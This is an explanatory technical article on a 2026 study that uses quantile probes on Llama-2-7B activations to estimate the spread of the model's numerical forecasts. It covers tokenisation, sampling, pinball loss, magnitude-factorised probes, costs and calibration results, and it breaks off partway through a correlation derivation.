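# Do language-model activations encode uncertainty about numerical outputs? Quantile probes and their calibration

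## How a language model defines a distribution over numbers

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each unit of text that could come next. Developers train such models mainly on prose and code, but a series of numbers is also text. Given monthly sales figures separated by commas, a model assigns probabilities to the digits that could come next, and therefore to every number that could continue the series. The probabilities of these numbers form the model's predictive distribution for the next number. The wider this distribution is, the more the model's answers vary across repeated runs on the same series, and this variation expresses the model's uncertainty.

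The usual way to measure that scatter is to run the model repeatedly, which is slow. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) tested a faster method that estimates the distribution from the internal values the model computes while processing the series, before it generates any of the answer. They worked mostly with Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released openly in 2023. Whether this method can work depends on how a model that generates text one unit at a time produces a number.

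### A series as tokens

These units are called tokens. Each model comes with a tokeniser, a fixed set of rules that cuts text into pieces from a vocabulary, which for Llama-2 has about 32,000 entries. Many tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which gives frequent strings of characters their own tokens. This suits words better than numbers, where changing one digit can move all the cuts. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 42235630, which the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-3 cuts into 422, 35 and 630.

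Llama-2's tokeniser follows a simpler rule that splits every number into single digits, so 123.4 becomes five tokens: 1, 2, 3, the decimal point and 4 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Piskorz and colleagues chose the model for this property. Under this scheme, a number with a higher order of magnitude (power of ten) takes more tokens. More of it is therefore still unwritten when the first token appears, so it is harder to predict in advance.

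Splitting numbers into single digits is common but far from universal. *Benford's Curse* (2025) lists Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma2-9B and Llama-2-7B as single-digit models, and Llama-3.1-8B as a multi-digit one. According to *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into three-digit chunks from the left. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts from September 2026 that are consistent with the same three-digit grouping for two of Anthropic's Claude models. With three-digit chunks, the first token of 123.4 is 123, which gives the leading three digits but not the order of magnitude, because 1234.5 starts with the same token.

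It is unclear whether Phi-3.5-mini, one of the comparison models, gives each digit its own token. Piskorz and colleagues write that tokenisers outside the Llama-2 family do not encode digits separately. But *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports token counts for a Phi model that match one token per digit after a leading space. If the same holds for Phi-3.5-mini, its results belong with Llama-2's on this point.

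The layout of the series also matters. Piskorz and colleagues write the values in order with a comma after each, including the last, so that the next token has to begin a new number. Every value in a dataset has the same number of decimal places, from four for values between −1 and 1 down to one for values up to 10,000. They leave the values at their original scale because a number's size can hint at what it measures, such as a price or a population, and so help the model use relevant knowledge from training.

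### The probability of 123.4

Take the series "112.0, 115.3, 119.8, 121.1," as an example. The model has no table of numbers in which to look up the probability of 123.4. It has a probability for each possible next token, and once a token is in place it computes a new set of probabilities for the token after that. The probability of the whole number is the product of the steps:

p(t₁ t₂ … tₙ) = p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

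Here t₁ to tₙ are the tokens of the number in order, and the bar means "given", so p(3 | 12) is the probability that the next token is 3 after the series and the digits 12. For 123.4, which Piskorz and colleagues also use as an example, the product has five factors, one for each digit and one for the decimal point. The table lists these factors with invented probabilities and adds one for the comma that ends the number.

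| Token added | Probability at this step | Running product | Values still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 1 to 2, 10 to 20, 100 to 200, 1,000 to 2,000 and so on |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 12 to 13, 120 to 130, 1,200 to 1,300 and so on |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.216 | 123 to 124, 1,230 to 1,240 and so on |
| . | 0.95 | 0.205 | 123 to 124 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.0205 | 123.4 to 123.5 |
| , | 0.99 | 0.0203 | 123.4 |

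The digits come in order of importance, yet none of the first three settles how large the number is. After "123" the model may still write a decimal point, or it may write another digit and arrive at something ten times larger. Only the point fixes the order of magnitude, and in a whole number the end of the number does so. (Below one, the point comes early and settles less: 0.5 and 0.0005 share their first two tokens, and the size becomes clear at the first digit other than zero.)

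The comma in the last row matters for the same reason. Without it, the product is the probability of every string that begins with 123.4, including 123.47. Leaving it out causes larger errors with whole numbers. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) notes that p(1) × p(2 | 1) covers 12, but also everything from 120 to 130 and from 1,200 to 1,300. To fix this, the paper puts an end marker after every value in the prompt and includes the marker's probability in the product. In a comma-separated series, the comma can serve as the marker.

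Gruver and colleagues describe the chain as a hierarchy of bins. Each digit after the decimal point divides the current range into ten parts, so n decimal places give bins of width 10⁻ⁿ. Spreading each bin's probability evenly across its width gives a continuous density. In the example, a probability of 0.0205 over a bin 0.1 wide gives a density of about 0.2 per unit near 123.4. A distribution built this way can take almost any shape, including those a bell curve would fit badly, such as one with two peaks or a long tail on one side.

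Scoring a single candidate such as 123.4 takes little compute, but there are 10,000 candidates from 0.0 to 999.9 even with only one decimal place. Researchers therefore usually sample numbers from the model instead of scoring every candidate.

### Ten samples and what they show

To draw one sample, a program picks the first token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, asks for the next set of probabilities and continues until the number ends. Repeating this from the same series gives a list of numbers, the empirical distribution, which approximates the predictive distribution more closely as the list grows. Suppose that ten runs on the example series return these values, here in order of size:

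118.2, 120.5, 121.9, 122.6, 123.1, 123.4, 124.0, 125.3, 127.8, 141.0

A quantile is the value below which a stated share of a distribution lies. A short list needs a convention, and a simple one takes the smallest listed value that has at least the stated share of the list at or below it. By that rule the 0.25 quantile is the third value, 121.9, and the 0.75 quantile is the eighth, 125.3. The 0.5 quantile, or median, is 123.1. (Most software interpolates between neighbouring values and returns slightly different figures.)

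The interquartile range (IQR) is the distance between the 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, which is 3.4 here. It measures the spread of the middle half of the distribution and is not affected by the extremes, which is useful when a model can add an extra digit before the decimal point. If the last sample had been 1410.0, the mean would have risen from about 125 to about 252, but the IQR would still have been 3.4.

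Pairs of quantiles also give intervals. The range from the 0.25 to the 0.75 quantile is a 50% interval, and the range from the 0.05 to the 0.95 quantile, here 118.2 to 141.0, is a 90% interval. The percentage is the nominal level, which is the share of values the interval should contain, and coverage is the share it actually contains. Ten samples are too few for coverage to match the nominal level closely, and here the 50% interval contains six of the ten values and the 90% interval contains all of them. More samples help, but less so for extreme quantiles. Even with 100 samples, the 0.025 quantile depends on the two or three lowest values.

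In 2023 Gruver and colleagues showed that GPT-3 and Llama-2-70B could continue time series zero-shot (without training on the task) about as well as purpose-built forecasting models. Their method, LLMTime, draws about 20 samples for each future step, takes the median as the forecast and uses the quantiles to express uncertainty. For GPT-3 they put spaces between the digits so that each digit became one token, and they rescaled the values and dropped the decimal point.

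Requeima and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 from evenly spaced series to general regression, with written descriptions of the problem in the prompt. They kept the original scale and the decimal point, and usually drew 50 samples per prediction. They also drew 1,000 samples at each of several points and compared the histograms with distributions they computed from the token probabilities. The two looked similar, which supports using a large number of samples to approximate the model's distribution.

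Piskorz and colleagues draw 100 samples per series. They estimate that a model the size of Llama-2-7B uses about 14 billion arithmetic operations to generate each token, so drawing 100 samples of a five-digit number takes about seven trillion.

### Temperature and top-p

The samples also depend on two settings that change the probabilities before each draw. Both mainly affect the tails, where the outer quantiles lie.

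Temperature rescales the model's raw scores for the tokens. If token i has score uᵢ, its probability at temperature t is exp(uᵢ / t) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. This is equivalent to raising each of the model's original probabilities to the power 1/t and rescaling them to sum to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the likely tokens, while raising it spreads probability more evenly.

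In the worked chain, the decimal point had a probability of 0.95 after "123". Suppose the remaining 0.05 belongs to a single digit, which would make the number greater than 1,000. At a temperature of 0.5, that digit's probability falls to about 0.003, and at a temperature of 2, it rises to about 0.19.

Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p sampling, removes unlikely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) defines the nucleus as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Tokens outside the set get a probability of zero, and the rest are scaled up so that they sum to 1. If the candidates for the next digit are 3, 4, 2, 5 and 9, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, a top-p of 0.95 keeps the first four, which sum to 0.97, and drops the 9.

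Holtzman et al. designed top-p sampling for prose. In text from GPT-2, thousands of individually improbable words together had enough probability to make a passage incoherent. In a numerical forecast, however, the improbable tokens may form the tail that an interval should describe. If top-p is 0.95 and the decimal point after "123" has probability 0.95, the decimal point is the only token kept, so no sample that starts with 123 can exceed 124. Because the rule applies at every token, it can remove up to 23% of the original probability over five tokens (1 − 0.95⁵), though a cut at the last decimal place hardly changes the value.

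Piskorz and colleagues use a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95. For Llama-2-7B, they also restrict generation to digits, the decimal point and signs, and discard any series if one of its 100 attempts fails to produce a valid number. Their probes therefore have to match the distribution that these settings produce, which has somewhat shorter tails than the model's unaltered probabilities would give. Requeima and colleagues found forecasting performance "surprisingly insensitive" to both temperature and top-p. This is reassuring about the centre of the distribution, but the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles can move inwards without changing the median.

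### Before the first digit

Llama-2-7B passes its input through 32 layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. At every layer, the model computes a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token, called the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer. The model uses the last layer's activation at the final comma of the series to compute the probabilities for the first token of the next number.

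A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict a quantity from such activations, while the language model stays unchanged. For the example series, a quantile probe would take the activations at the final comma and estimate the quantiles, 121.9 and 125.3, without drawing any samples. Piskorz and colleagues train theirs with the pinball loss, an error measure whose expected value is smallest when the prediction equals the chosen quantile.

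The first token's probabilities do not determine these values. A model might spread its answers evenly between 123 and 124 for one series, and between 100 and 200 for another. The first token is almost certainly 1 in both cases, but the IQR is about 0.5 in the first and 50 in the second. If the spread can be read from the activations at the final comma, they must contain more information than the model needs to choose the first digit.

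It is an empirical question whether the activations at the final comma already contain the spread of the numbers the model would go on to write, or whether that spread develops only as the model writes the digits. One reason to doubt that they contain it is that the model has to produce only one token at that position and runs again after each digit, so it could work out later digits when it reaches them. But a good choice of first digit often depends on the size of the whole number. For a series that hovers around 100, the model must divide its probability between 9 (as in 98.6) and 1 (as in 102.3), which is hard to do well without some estimate of both the value and its uncertainty. Piskorz and colleagues also cite interpretability research on ordinary text in which activations carried information about tokens several steps ahead.

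## How a quantile probe is built and trained

The quantile probe of Piskorz and colleagues takes as input the activations from the last eight layers of Llama-2-7B at the final comma in the example series "112.0, 115.3, 119.8, 121.1,". Joining these activations end to end gives a single vector of 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers.

This vector goes into a small neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all 32,768 inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and the network's outputs are weighted sums of the 512 results. Training adjusts these weights, which number about 17 million. The hidden layer lets the probe do some computation of its own, so an accurate probe shows that the answer can be computed from the activations, but not that the model stores it there explicitly.

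### Why squared error fails

The simplest design would have the network output one number, such as the mean of the model's samples, and penalise the squared difference from the correct value. This works badly when the correct values range from thousandths to thousands. Suppose the outputs are 10% too low for two series whose correct values are 1.2 and 1,200. The errors are 0.12 and 120, so the larger number adds a million times as much to the squared-error loss. Training changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is twice the error and therefore a thousand times steeper for the larger number. As a result, the network learns mostly to fit the large numbers.

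*Neural Regression For Scale-Varying Targets* (Khakhar and Buckman, 2022) gives the extreme example of predicting the half-lives of isotopes, which range from about 10⁻²⁴ to 10³⁰ seconds. A network trained with squared error could predict zero for every short-lived isotope with almost no increase in its loss. Rescaling all the targets to a standard deviation of one does not help, because dividing them all by the same number preserves their ratios. In Khakhar and Buckman's experiments, networks trained on a large-scale and a small-scale task together failed on the small-scale one, whether they used squared error, rescaled targets or absolute error. Khakhar and Buckman solved this by predicting each number digit by digit, which is the slow process that a probe is meant to replace.

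Taking logarithms would compress the range, but they are defined only for positive numbers, and many of the series here go below zero. Piskorz and colleagues report that training was not stable with log-scaling either.

### Splitting off the power of ten

Their solution, the magnitude-factorised probe, predicts a number in two parts. The first part is its order of magnitude:

m(y) = ⌊log₁₀ |y|⌋

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. The logarithm of 347 is about 2.54, so m is 2 and the scaled value is 347 / 10² = 3.47. Similarly, 0.0052 becomes class −3 with scaled value 5.2, and −347 becomes class 2 with scaled value −3.47. Apart from its sign, every scaled value lies between 1 and 10, so a given percentage error counts about as much for a small number as for a large one.

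A classifier network predicts the class by assigning a probability to each power of ten from 10⁻³ up to the largest in the dataset, which makes at most eight classes. This fixed list becomes a limitation on real data with larger numbers. The training loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The loss is 0.03 when that probability is 0.97 and 2.3 when it is 0.10.

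A separate regressor network predicts the scaled value. It receives the same 32,768 numbers plus a candidate power of ten, 10ᵏ, and returns a scaled value rₖ suited to that candidate. The final prediction averages over the three most probable classes:

ŷ = Σₖ pₖ · rₖ · 10ᵏ

Suppose the correct value is 347 and the classifier gives probabilities of 0.97 to class 2, 0.02 to class 1 and 0.01 to class 3. If the regressor returns 3.47, 9.0 and 1.2 for those classes, in that order, the candidates are 347, 90 and 1,200, and the prediction is 336.6 + 1.8 + 12.0 = 350.4. The 1% probability on class 3 raises the prediction by several units.

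The split also creates a jump at every power of ten, where nearly equal numbers can have different classes and very different scaled values. For example, 999 belongs to class 2 with a scaled value of 9.99, while 1,001 belongs to class 3 with a scaled value of 1.001. Averaging over classes can smooth out this jump. If the classifier divides its probability evenly between the two classes and the regressor returns 9.99 for class 2 and 1.00 for class 3, the prediction is 999.5.

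The averaging works only if the regressor learns the right scaled value for each candidate class, and training with the published loss does not always achieve this. The loss takes the regressor's output for the class that the classifier rates most likely, and compares it with the correct value divided by its true power of ten. If the classifier rates class 3 most likely for 999, training pulls the class 3 output towards 9.99, which represents 9,990, when the output should be 0.999. The problem arises only when the classifier's top class is wrong, but near a power of ten those are the cases that need averaging.

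Predicting the exponent separately is an older idea than this probe. In *An Empirical Investigation of Contextualized Number Prediction*, Spokoyny and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2020) trained models to fill in missing numbers in financial news and scientific papers. One of their designs predicts a power of ten and then a scaled value given that power. They found that designs with such a discrete choice, which can produce several peaks, beat those that transformed a single bell-like curve. They trained their models for the task, whereas Piskorz and colleagues apply the idea to a language model whose weights stay fixed.

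### The pinball loss

Squared error leads a network towards the mean. To get a quantile, Piskorz and colleagues use the pinball loss, which they take from Koenker and Hallock's survey *Quantile Regression* (2001). For a quantile level τ, a prediction q and one sample y from the model, it is

loss(τ, q, y) = max( τ · (y − q), (1 − τ) · (q − y) )

When τ = 0.75, the loss is 0.75 times the distance to a sample above the prediction and 0.25 times the distance to a sample below it. This penalizes predicting too low three times as much per unit as predicting too high, so the prediction that minimizes the loss lies above the median of the samples.

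The ten samples for the example series were 118.2, 120.5, 121.9, 122.6, 123.1, 123.4, 124.0, 125.3, 127.8 and 141.0, and their 0.75 quantile was 125.3. The table gives the total loss over the ten samples for each of four candidate predictions.

| Prediction q | Cost of samples above q | Cost of samples below q | Total | Average per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123.1 | 19.50 | 2.30 | 21.80 | 2.18 |
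| 124.0 | 16.58 | 3.58 | 20.15 | 2.02 |
| 125.3 | 13.65 | 5.85 | 19.50 | 1.95 |
| 127.8 | 9.90 | 10.85 | 20.75 | 2.08 |

The total is lowest at a prediction of 125.3. Between 124.0 and 125.3, seven samples are below the prediction and three are above it. Raising the prediction by one unit there adds 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 to the total and subtracts 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, so the total falls. Past 125.3, eight samples are below and two are above, so the same step adds 2.00 and subtracts only 1.50. The position of the minimum depends only on these counts. If the highest sample were 1410.0 instead of 141.0, all four totals would rise by the same amount and the minimum would still be at 125.3.

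The same argument works for any continuous distribution. Let F(q) be the share of the distribution below q. As List (2021) shows in *The Earth Mover's Pinball Loss*, the slope of the expected loss is

(1 − τ) · F(q) − τ · (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

The slope is negative when F(q), the share of the distribution below q, is less than τ, and positive when it is greater. The minimum is therefore where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ quantile.

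A loss close to the minimum does not guarantee an accurate quantile, though. *Estimating conditional quantiles with the help of the pinball loss* (Steinwart and Christmann, 2011) proves bounds on how far off the estimated quantile can be for a given excess loss, and these bounds are weaker when little probability lies near the quantile. This is because, by the slope formula, a prediction that is off by a small distance d raises the expected loss by about f · d² / 2, where f is the distribution's density at the quantile. On a bell curve, the density at the 0.975 quantile is about a seventh of the density at the median, so the same error raises the expected loss by about a seventh as much. The outer quantiles, which set the 95% interval, therefore get the weakest training signal.

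### Seven quantiles, one loss

The quantile probe predicts quantiles at seven levels: 0.025, 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 and 0.975. These give the median, the IQR, and the 90% and 95% intervals. Each level has its own magnitude-factorised predictor, made up of a classifier and a regressor, and all seven predictors share the same input.

Their training targets are the 100 raw samples for each series. The empirical quantile of those samples, written q̃, serves only to set the correct class and the scale. For each level, the regression part of the loss is the average of

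loss( τ, r, y / 10^m(q̃) )

over all samples y and all series in the batch, where r is the predicted scaled value. In the example, q̃ for the 0.75 level is 125.3, in class 2. The samples enter the loss as 1.182, 1.205 and so on up to 1.410, and the best r is 1.253. Dividing every sample by the same positive number divides the quantile by that number too, so the minimum still falls in the right place.

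This scaling matters even though the pinball loss grows in proportion to the distance from a sample, not its square. Without scaling, errors on series in the thousands would make up most of the total loss, and a slight improvement on those series could outweigh a large drop in accuracy on series below one.

The full loss adds up the seven levels:

L = Σₛ ( L_order,ₛ + β · L_val,ₛ )

Here s runs over the levels, L_order is the classifier's cross-entropy and L_val is the pinball loss. In the listed settings, L_order has a weight of 100 and L_val a weight of 50. Piskorz and colleagues train both parts together because they found no significant gain from training the classifiers first. For probes that predict a single number, training the classifier before the regressor worked better. On held-out series, the quantile probe's IQRs correlate strongly with those of the samples, and its intervals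 have close to nominal coverage.

### Quantiles out of order

The 0.025 quantile of a distribution can never be higher than the 0.05 quantile, but no term in the loss enforces this. Since each level has its own weights, the probe might return 118.9 for the 0.025 quantile and 118.4 for the 0.05 quantile. Statisticians call this quantile crossing. The magnitude split can also cause crossing, because a wrong class at one level can shift that quantile by a factor of ten without moving the others.

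Crossing can be common when researchers fit many quantiles separately. *A PyTorch Framework for Scalable Non-Crossing Quantile Regression* (2025) reports that, with 100 levels, more than 80% of observations in complex data with varying spread had at least one pair of neighbouring quantiles out of order. With seven levels, far fewer pairs can cross. Crossing is most likely in the two closest pairs, 0.025 with 0.05 and 0.95 with 0.975, where data are also sparse. Piskorz and colleagues do not report how often their quantiles cross.

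The simplest way to fix crossed quantiles is to sort the predicted values. Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, prove that sorting brings an estimated quantile curve closer to the true one whenever the original is out of order. Sorting requires no retraining, so it works on an existing probe.

A network's design can also prevent quantiles from crossing. *Deep Distributional Learning with Non-crossing Quantile Network* (Shen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network that predicts the average of all the quantiles and, separately, the gap between each quantile and the next. The gaps pass through a function whose output is always positive, so the quantiles come out in order. Combining this with the magnitude split would take some redesign, since neighbouring quantiles such as 995 and 1,004 can belong to different classes.

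### The training series

Most of the experiments use synthetic series, which Piskorz and colleagues cut from curves of seven kinds.

| Kind | Formula | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | sin(x) | a regular wave |
| Sine with trend | 0.2 · sin(x) + x/450 | a small wave on a slow rise |
| Sinc | sinc(x) | a wave that dies away |
| Scaled sine | (x − 30)/50 · sin(x − 30) | a wave that grows with distance from x = 30 |
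| Beat | sin(x) · sin(x/2) | two waves multiplied together |
| Gaussian wave | exp(−(x − 2)²/2) · cos(10π(x − 2)) | a short burst of oscillation |
| Random | uniform between −1 and 1 | no pattern |

Each curve has 120 evenly spaced points for x between 0 and 60. A multiplier on x stretches or compresses the pattern. Random noise with a variance of 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 then makes the curve harder to predict. At the highest setting, the noise has a standard deviation of about a third of a plain sine wave's amplitude. Finally, the curve is multiplied by a random factor between 0 and D and shifted up or down by a random amount up to D, where D is 1, 10, 1,000 or 10,000. The mixture is meant to make the model nearly certain of the next value for some curves and very unsure for others.

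The procedure cuts ten windows from each finished curve at each of twelve lengths between 3 and 40 values. The 33,600 series for each value of D therefore come from 280 curves. Many of the windows must overlap, since ten separate windows of 40 values do not fit into 120 points. The series are split at random into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data, and the described procedure does not keep windows from the same curve together. A held-out series may therefore share most of its values, including the noise, with training series. This makes the synthetic test easier than a test on new curves.

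The training targets are the 100 samples per series described earlier. For models other than Llama-2-7B, Piskorz and colleagues do not restrict which tokens can be sampled. If a sample from one of these models is invalid, they keep the series and continue sampling until they have 100 valid numbers.

They then pool the series from all four scales and sort them into bins by the size of the median sample, with at most 12,000 series per bin, so that large numbers do not dominate. They build four datasets from this pool, of about 18,000, 30,000, 48,000 and 60,000 series. Each contains only series whose sample mean, sample median and greedy answer (the number the model writes when it always takes the most probable token) are smaller in size than D, so the dataset for D = 10,000 contains small numbers as well as large ones.

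The condition on the mean also removes some of the series with the most extreme samples. Suppose 99 samples are close to 0.5 and one is 60. The mean is about 1.1, so the condition excludes the series from the dataset for D = 1, even though its median and IQR are unremarkable. Rare samples with an extra digit or two are part of the model's predictive distribution, but the smallest-scale probe is trained on fewer of them than the model produces.

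Training runs for up to 600 passes over the data and stops early if performance on the validation series does not improve for 200 passes. The network could memorise much of its training data, since it has about 34 million weights for each predicted statistic and some 14,000 training series at the smallest scale. To limit this, Piskorz and colleagues stop training early and strongly penalise large weights.

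### A first test on single numbers

Before predicting quantiles, Piskorz and colleagues tested whether probes could predict single values from the activations. They trained separate probes for the mean of the 100 samples, their median and the greedy answer.

On the combined dataset of about 66,000 series, the classifiers found the correct power of ten more than 90% of the time. The model has not yet written any digit at that point, so its activations contain information about the size of the whole number. However, the size of the next value is often obvious from the series. After "119.8, 121.1," almost any forecaster would predict a value in the hundreds. The accuracy figure has no baseline, such as copying the last value's power of ten, so it is hard to say how much of it reflects the model's own prediction.

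The test at the smallest scale, with values between −1 and 1, does have baselines. The probe predicted the mean of the samples with a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average of the series, 0.087 for repeating its last value, and 0.260 for guessing the average of the whole training set. The probe's typical miss was about 0.08, so it is accurate to roughly the first decimal place, while the model's outputs have four. The baselines are weak because none of them learns how the curves behave. They don't show how much of the probe's accuracy a network could match by forecasting from the series alone, without the model's activations.

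For the greedy answer, the error was 0.015, more than twice as large. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that this answer is a by-product of generating token by token rather than an explicit function of the predictive distribution. The token probabilities determine the greedy answer, but a small change in them can make it jump. If a series stays near 100 and the model gives the first digits 9 and 1 almost equal probability, a tiny shift can change the greedy answer from 98.6 to 102.3. The mean would hardly move, so it is easier to predict.

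Four other models gave similar results: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Phi-3.5-mini and a version of Llama-8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Their errors were 0.007 to 0.009 for the mean and 0.016 to 0.020 for the greedy answer. For the median, the errors were 0.012 or 0.013, about twice Llama-2-7B's 0.006.

Piskorz and colleagues also trained probes on single layers, from the 16th to the 32nd. The last layers were the most useful for predicting the greedy answer, though the differences were small. Information about the mean was concentrated around layer 30. Probes that combined several layers performed better than any single-layer probe.

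An ordinary network with the same inputs, the same learning rate and one hidden layer of 512 units served as a baseline to test whether the magnitude split justified its added complexity. The table lists the squared errors at the smallest scale.

| Target | Magnitude-factorised probe | Ordinary network | Ordinary network with log-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0061 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |
| Median | 0.0058 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |
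| Greedy answer | 0.0150 | 0.0255 | 0.0400 |

The split reduces the error by about a third for the mean and by about two fifths for the other two targets. This dataset has the narrowest range of magnitudes, so an ordinary network should have the least trouble with it, and the advantage may well be larger on other datasets. Part of the advantage could come from size, though, since the magnitude-factorised probe uses two networks and the ordinary probe uses one. Piskorz and colleagues conclude more generally that when a probe fails to find something, the cause may be the probe rather than the activations. In this case, the ordinary network would have made the activations look less informative than they are.

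### What it costs

Once trained, the probe takes little compute to run. Piskorz and colleagues estimate that predicting seven quantiles takes about 235 million operations, compared with 14 billion for a single token from Llama-2-7B. These figures count one operation per weight for the probe but two for the language model. At two operations per weight for both, the probe needs about 470 million operations, a thirtieth of what the language model needs for one token.

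Estimating the median with the probe took 0.034 seconds on one H100 graphics processor, including the pass through the language model that produces the activations. Generating one sample took 1.59 seconds, or 47 times as long. Generating 100 samples took 3.28 seconds, about twice as long as generating one, because the processor can generate many samples in parallel. These times are averages over 100 series of 20 values each.

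The 47-fold gap probably overstates how much slower sampling has to be. If one pass through the model takes at most 0.034 seconds, generating an eight-token number should take less than 0.3 seconds. The measured 1.59 seconds therefore suggests overhead in the sampling code, which a better implementation could reduce. Even then, the probe would be several times faster than drawing a single sample, and estimating spread requires more than one.

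These timings also leave out the time needed to create the probe. Generating the samples for one scale took up to 10 hours, and training one probe took up to 4 more. The data for one scale required 100 samples for each of 33,600 series. If sampling a new series takes as much computation as sampling a training series, the probe saves computation only after it has replaced sampling on more than 33,600 new series. Anyone with fewer series to forecast would do better to sample from the model directly, unless an existing probe works on their data. A probe also works only for the language model it was trained on and requires access to that model's activations, so it can't be used with models that companies offer only through a text interface.

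## Whether activations carry the spread of the model's samples

If the activations at the final comma encode the spread of the model's samples, a quantile probe should predict a wide interquartile range for series where the samples vary widely and a narrow one where they are similar. Piskorz and colleagues tested this on held-out series and found that the predicted and sampled spreads were correlated. It is harder to tell whether the language model or the probe computed the spread, and whether the model uses it when generating the number.

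### Predicted and sampled spread

For each series, Piskorz and colleagues divided the probe's predicted IQR by its predicted median, and the IQR of the 100 samples by the samples' median. In the running example, the samples have an IQR of 3.4 and a median of 123.1, so their ratio is 0.028. If the probe predicted 121.0, 123.5 and 125.5 for the 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles, its ratio would be 0.036.

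They divided the IQR by the median because IQRs grow with the size of the numbers. A model that is unsure by 3% has an IQR of about 0.03 on a series near 1 and about 30 on a series near 1,000. Without the division, a probe that got only the order of magnitude right would appear to track spread well.

When plotted against each other, the two sets of ratios lie close to the diagonal, where they would be equal. An unsigned summary of the study, Papernotes' *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Auto-Regression*, gives the Spearman correlation as 0.90. This measure is 1 when the probe ranks the series in the same order as the samples do, and about 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. Even a perfect probe would fall slightly short of 1, because an IQR estimated from 100 samples has a typical error of about 12% for a normal distribution.

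Piskorz and colleagues' quantile probes for Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini also had close to nominal coverage, so the method is not specific to Llama-2-7B.

A probe can rank series well by the spread of the model's samples and still misjudge how wide each spread is. The table lists the average absolute error of the predicted quartiles and median for Llama-2-7B, in the units of the series.

| Dataset scale D | Error at 0.25 quantile | Error at median | Error at 0.75 quantile |
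|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 14.8 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| 10,000 | 119.8 | 100.4 | 118.9 |

If the probe always got the width right and only placed the whole distribution too high or too low, the three errors in each row would be equal. At the smallest scale, the quartile errors are three times the median error. Subtracting the median error from each quartile error shows that the probe's distance from the 0.25 quantile to the median is off by at least 0.11 on average, and its distance from the median to the 0.75 quantile by at least 0.10.

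These errors are large for numbers below 1. For a curve with a scale factor of 0.5 and the highest noise setting, the noise alone would put the quartiles about 0.11 either side of the median, so the error is as large as the distance being predicted. The averages may make the probe look worse than it is, though. A few series on which the model sometimes writes an extra digit before the decimal point could account for much of the error, and the probe could be accurate on the rest. At the two largest scales, most of the quartile error could come from predicting the wrong location for the distribution.

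### Spread across the layers

Piskorz and colleagues repeated their single-layer test with quantile probes, again on layers 16 to 32. They scored each probe by its squared error on the median and by the Pearson correlation between predicted and sampled IQR. Predictions of the median, like those of the mean, were best around layer 30. Information about spread was distributed more evenly across the layers, and combining several layers again improved the predictions.

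The gain from joining layers may arise because different layers hold different parts of the information, or because the probe is larger. A probe on eight layers has eight times as many inputs as a probe on one, and about 17 million weights in its first step instead of 2 million. Testing a larger probe on a single layer would help to separate the two explanations.

An even profile is less informative than it may seem, because each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total that is passed on to the next, so what an early layer adds tends to stay readable in later ones. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found this for numbers in the input. Their probe uses the observation that models represent a number by its position along many waves of different lengths. In six models from three families, it usually recovered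 the number with more than 90% accuracy. A probe trained on one layer also worked on most others, apart from the first and the last, which they attribute mainly to the running total.

Two explanations therefore fit the finding that spread is about equally readable from layer 16 on. The model may estimate the spread before layer 16 and keep the estimate, or each layer from 16 on may hold enough information about the original series for the probe to compute the spread itself. Results for layers 1 to 15 would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether spread becomes readable at the same depth as the input values or several layers later.

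### Medians near zero

Dividing the IQR by the median corrects for scale, but when the median is close to zero, the ratio is very large whatever the IQR is. A probe that predicts the median well can then get the ratio nearly right, even if it has no information about spread.

The table shows three invented series and a probe that predicts every median correctly but always gives the same IQR, 0.3.

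| Series | Median | Sampled IQR | Sampled ratio | Probe's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.2 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Series A and B have the same spread, but their ratios differ by a factor of 100, and the probe reproduces that factor exactly. Series B and C differ in spread, which changes the sampled ratio by a factor of two, and the probe does not reproduce that change. On a plot that covers several powers of ten, all three points would still lie near the diagonal.

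Logarithms show how large this effect can be. The logarithm of the ratio is log(IQR) − log|median|, and the probe's version has a constant in place of log(IQR). If IQRs and medians vary independently, the correlation between the two logarithms is

r = √( Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₛ) )

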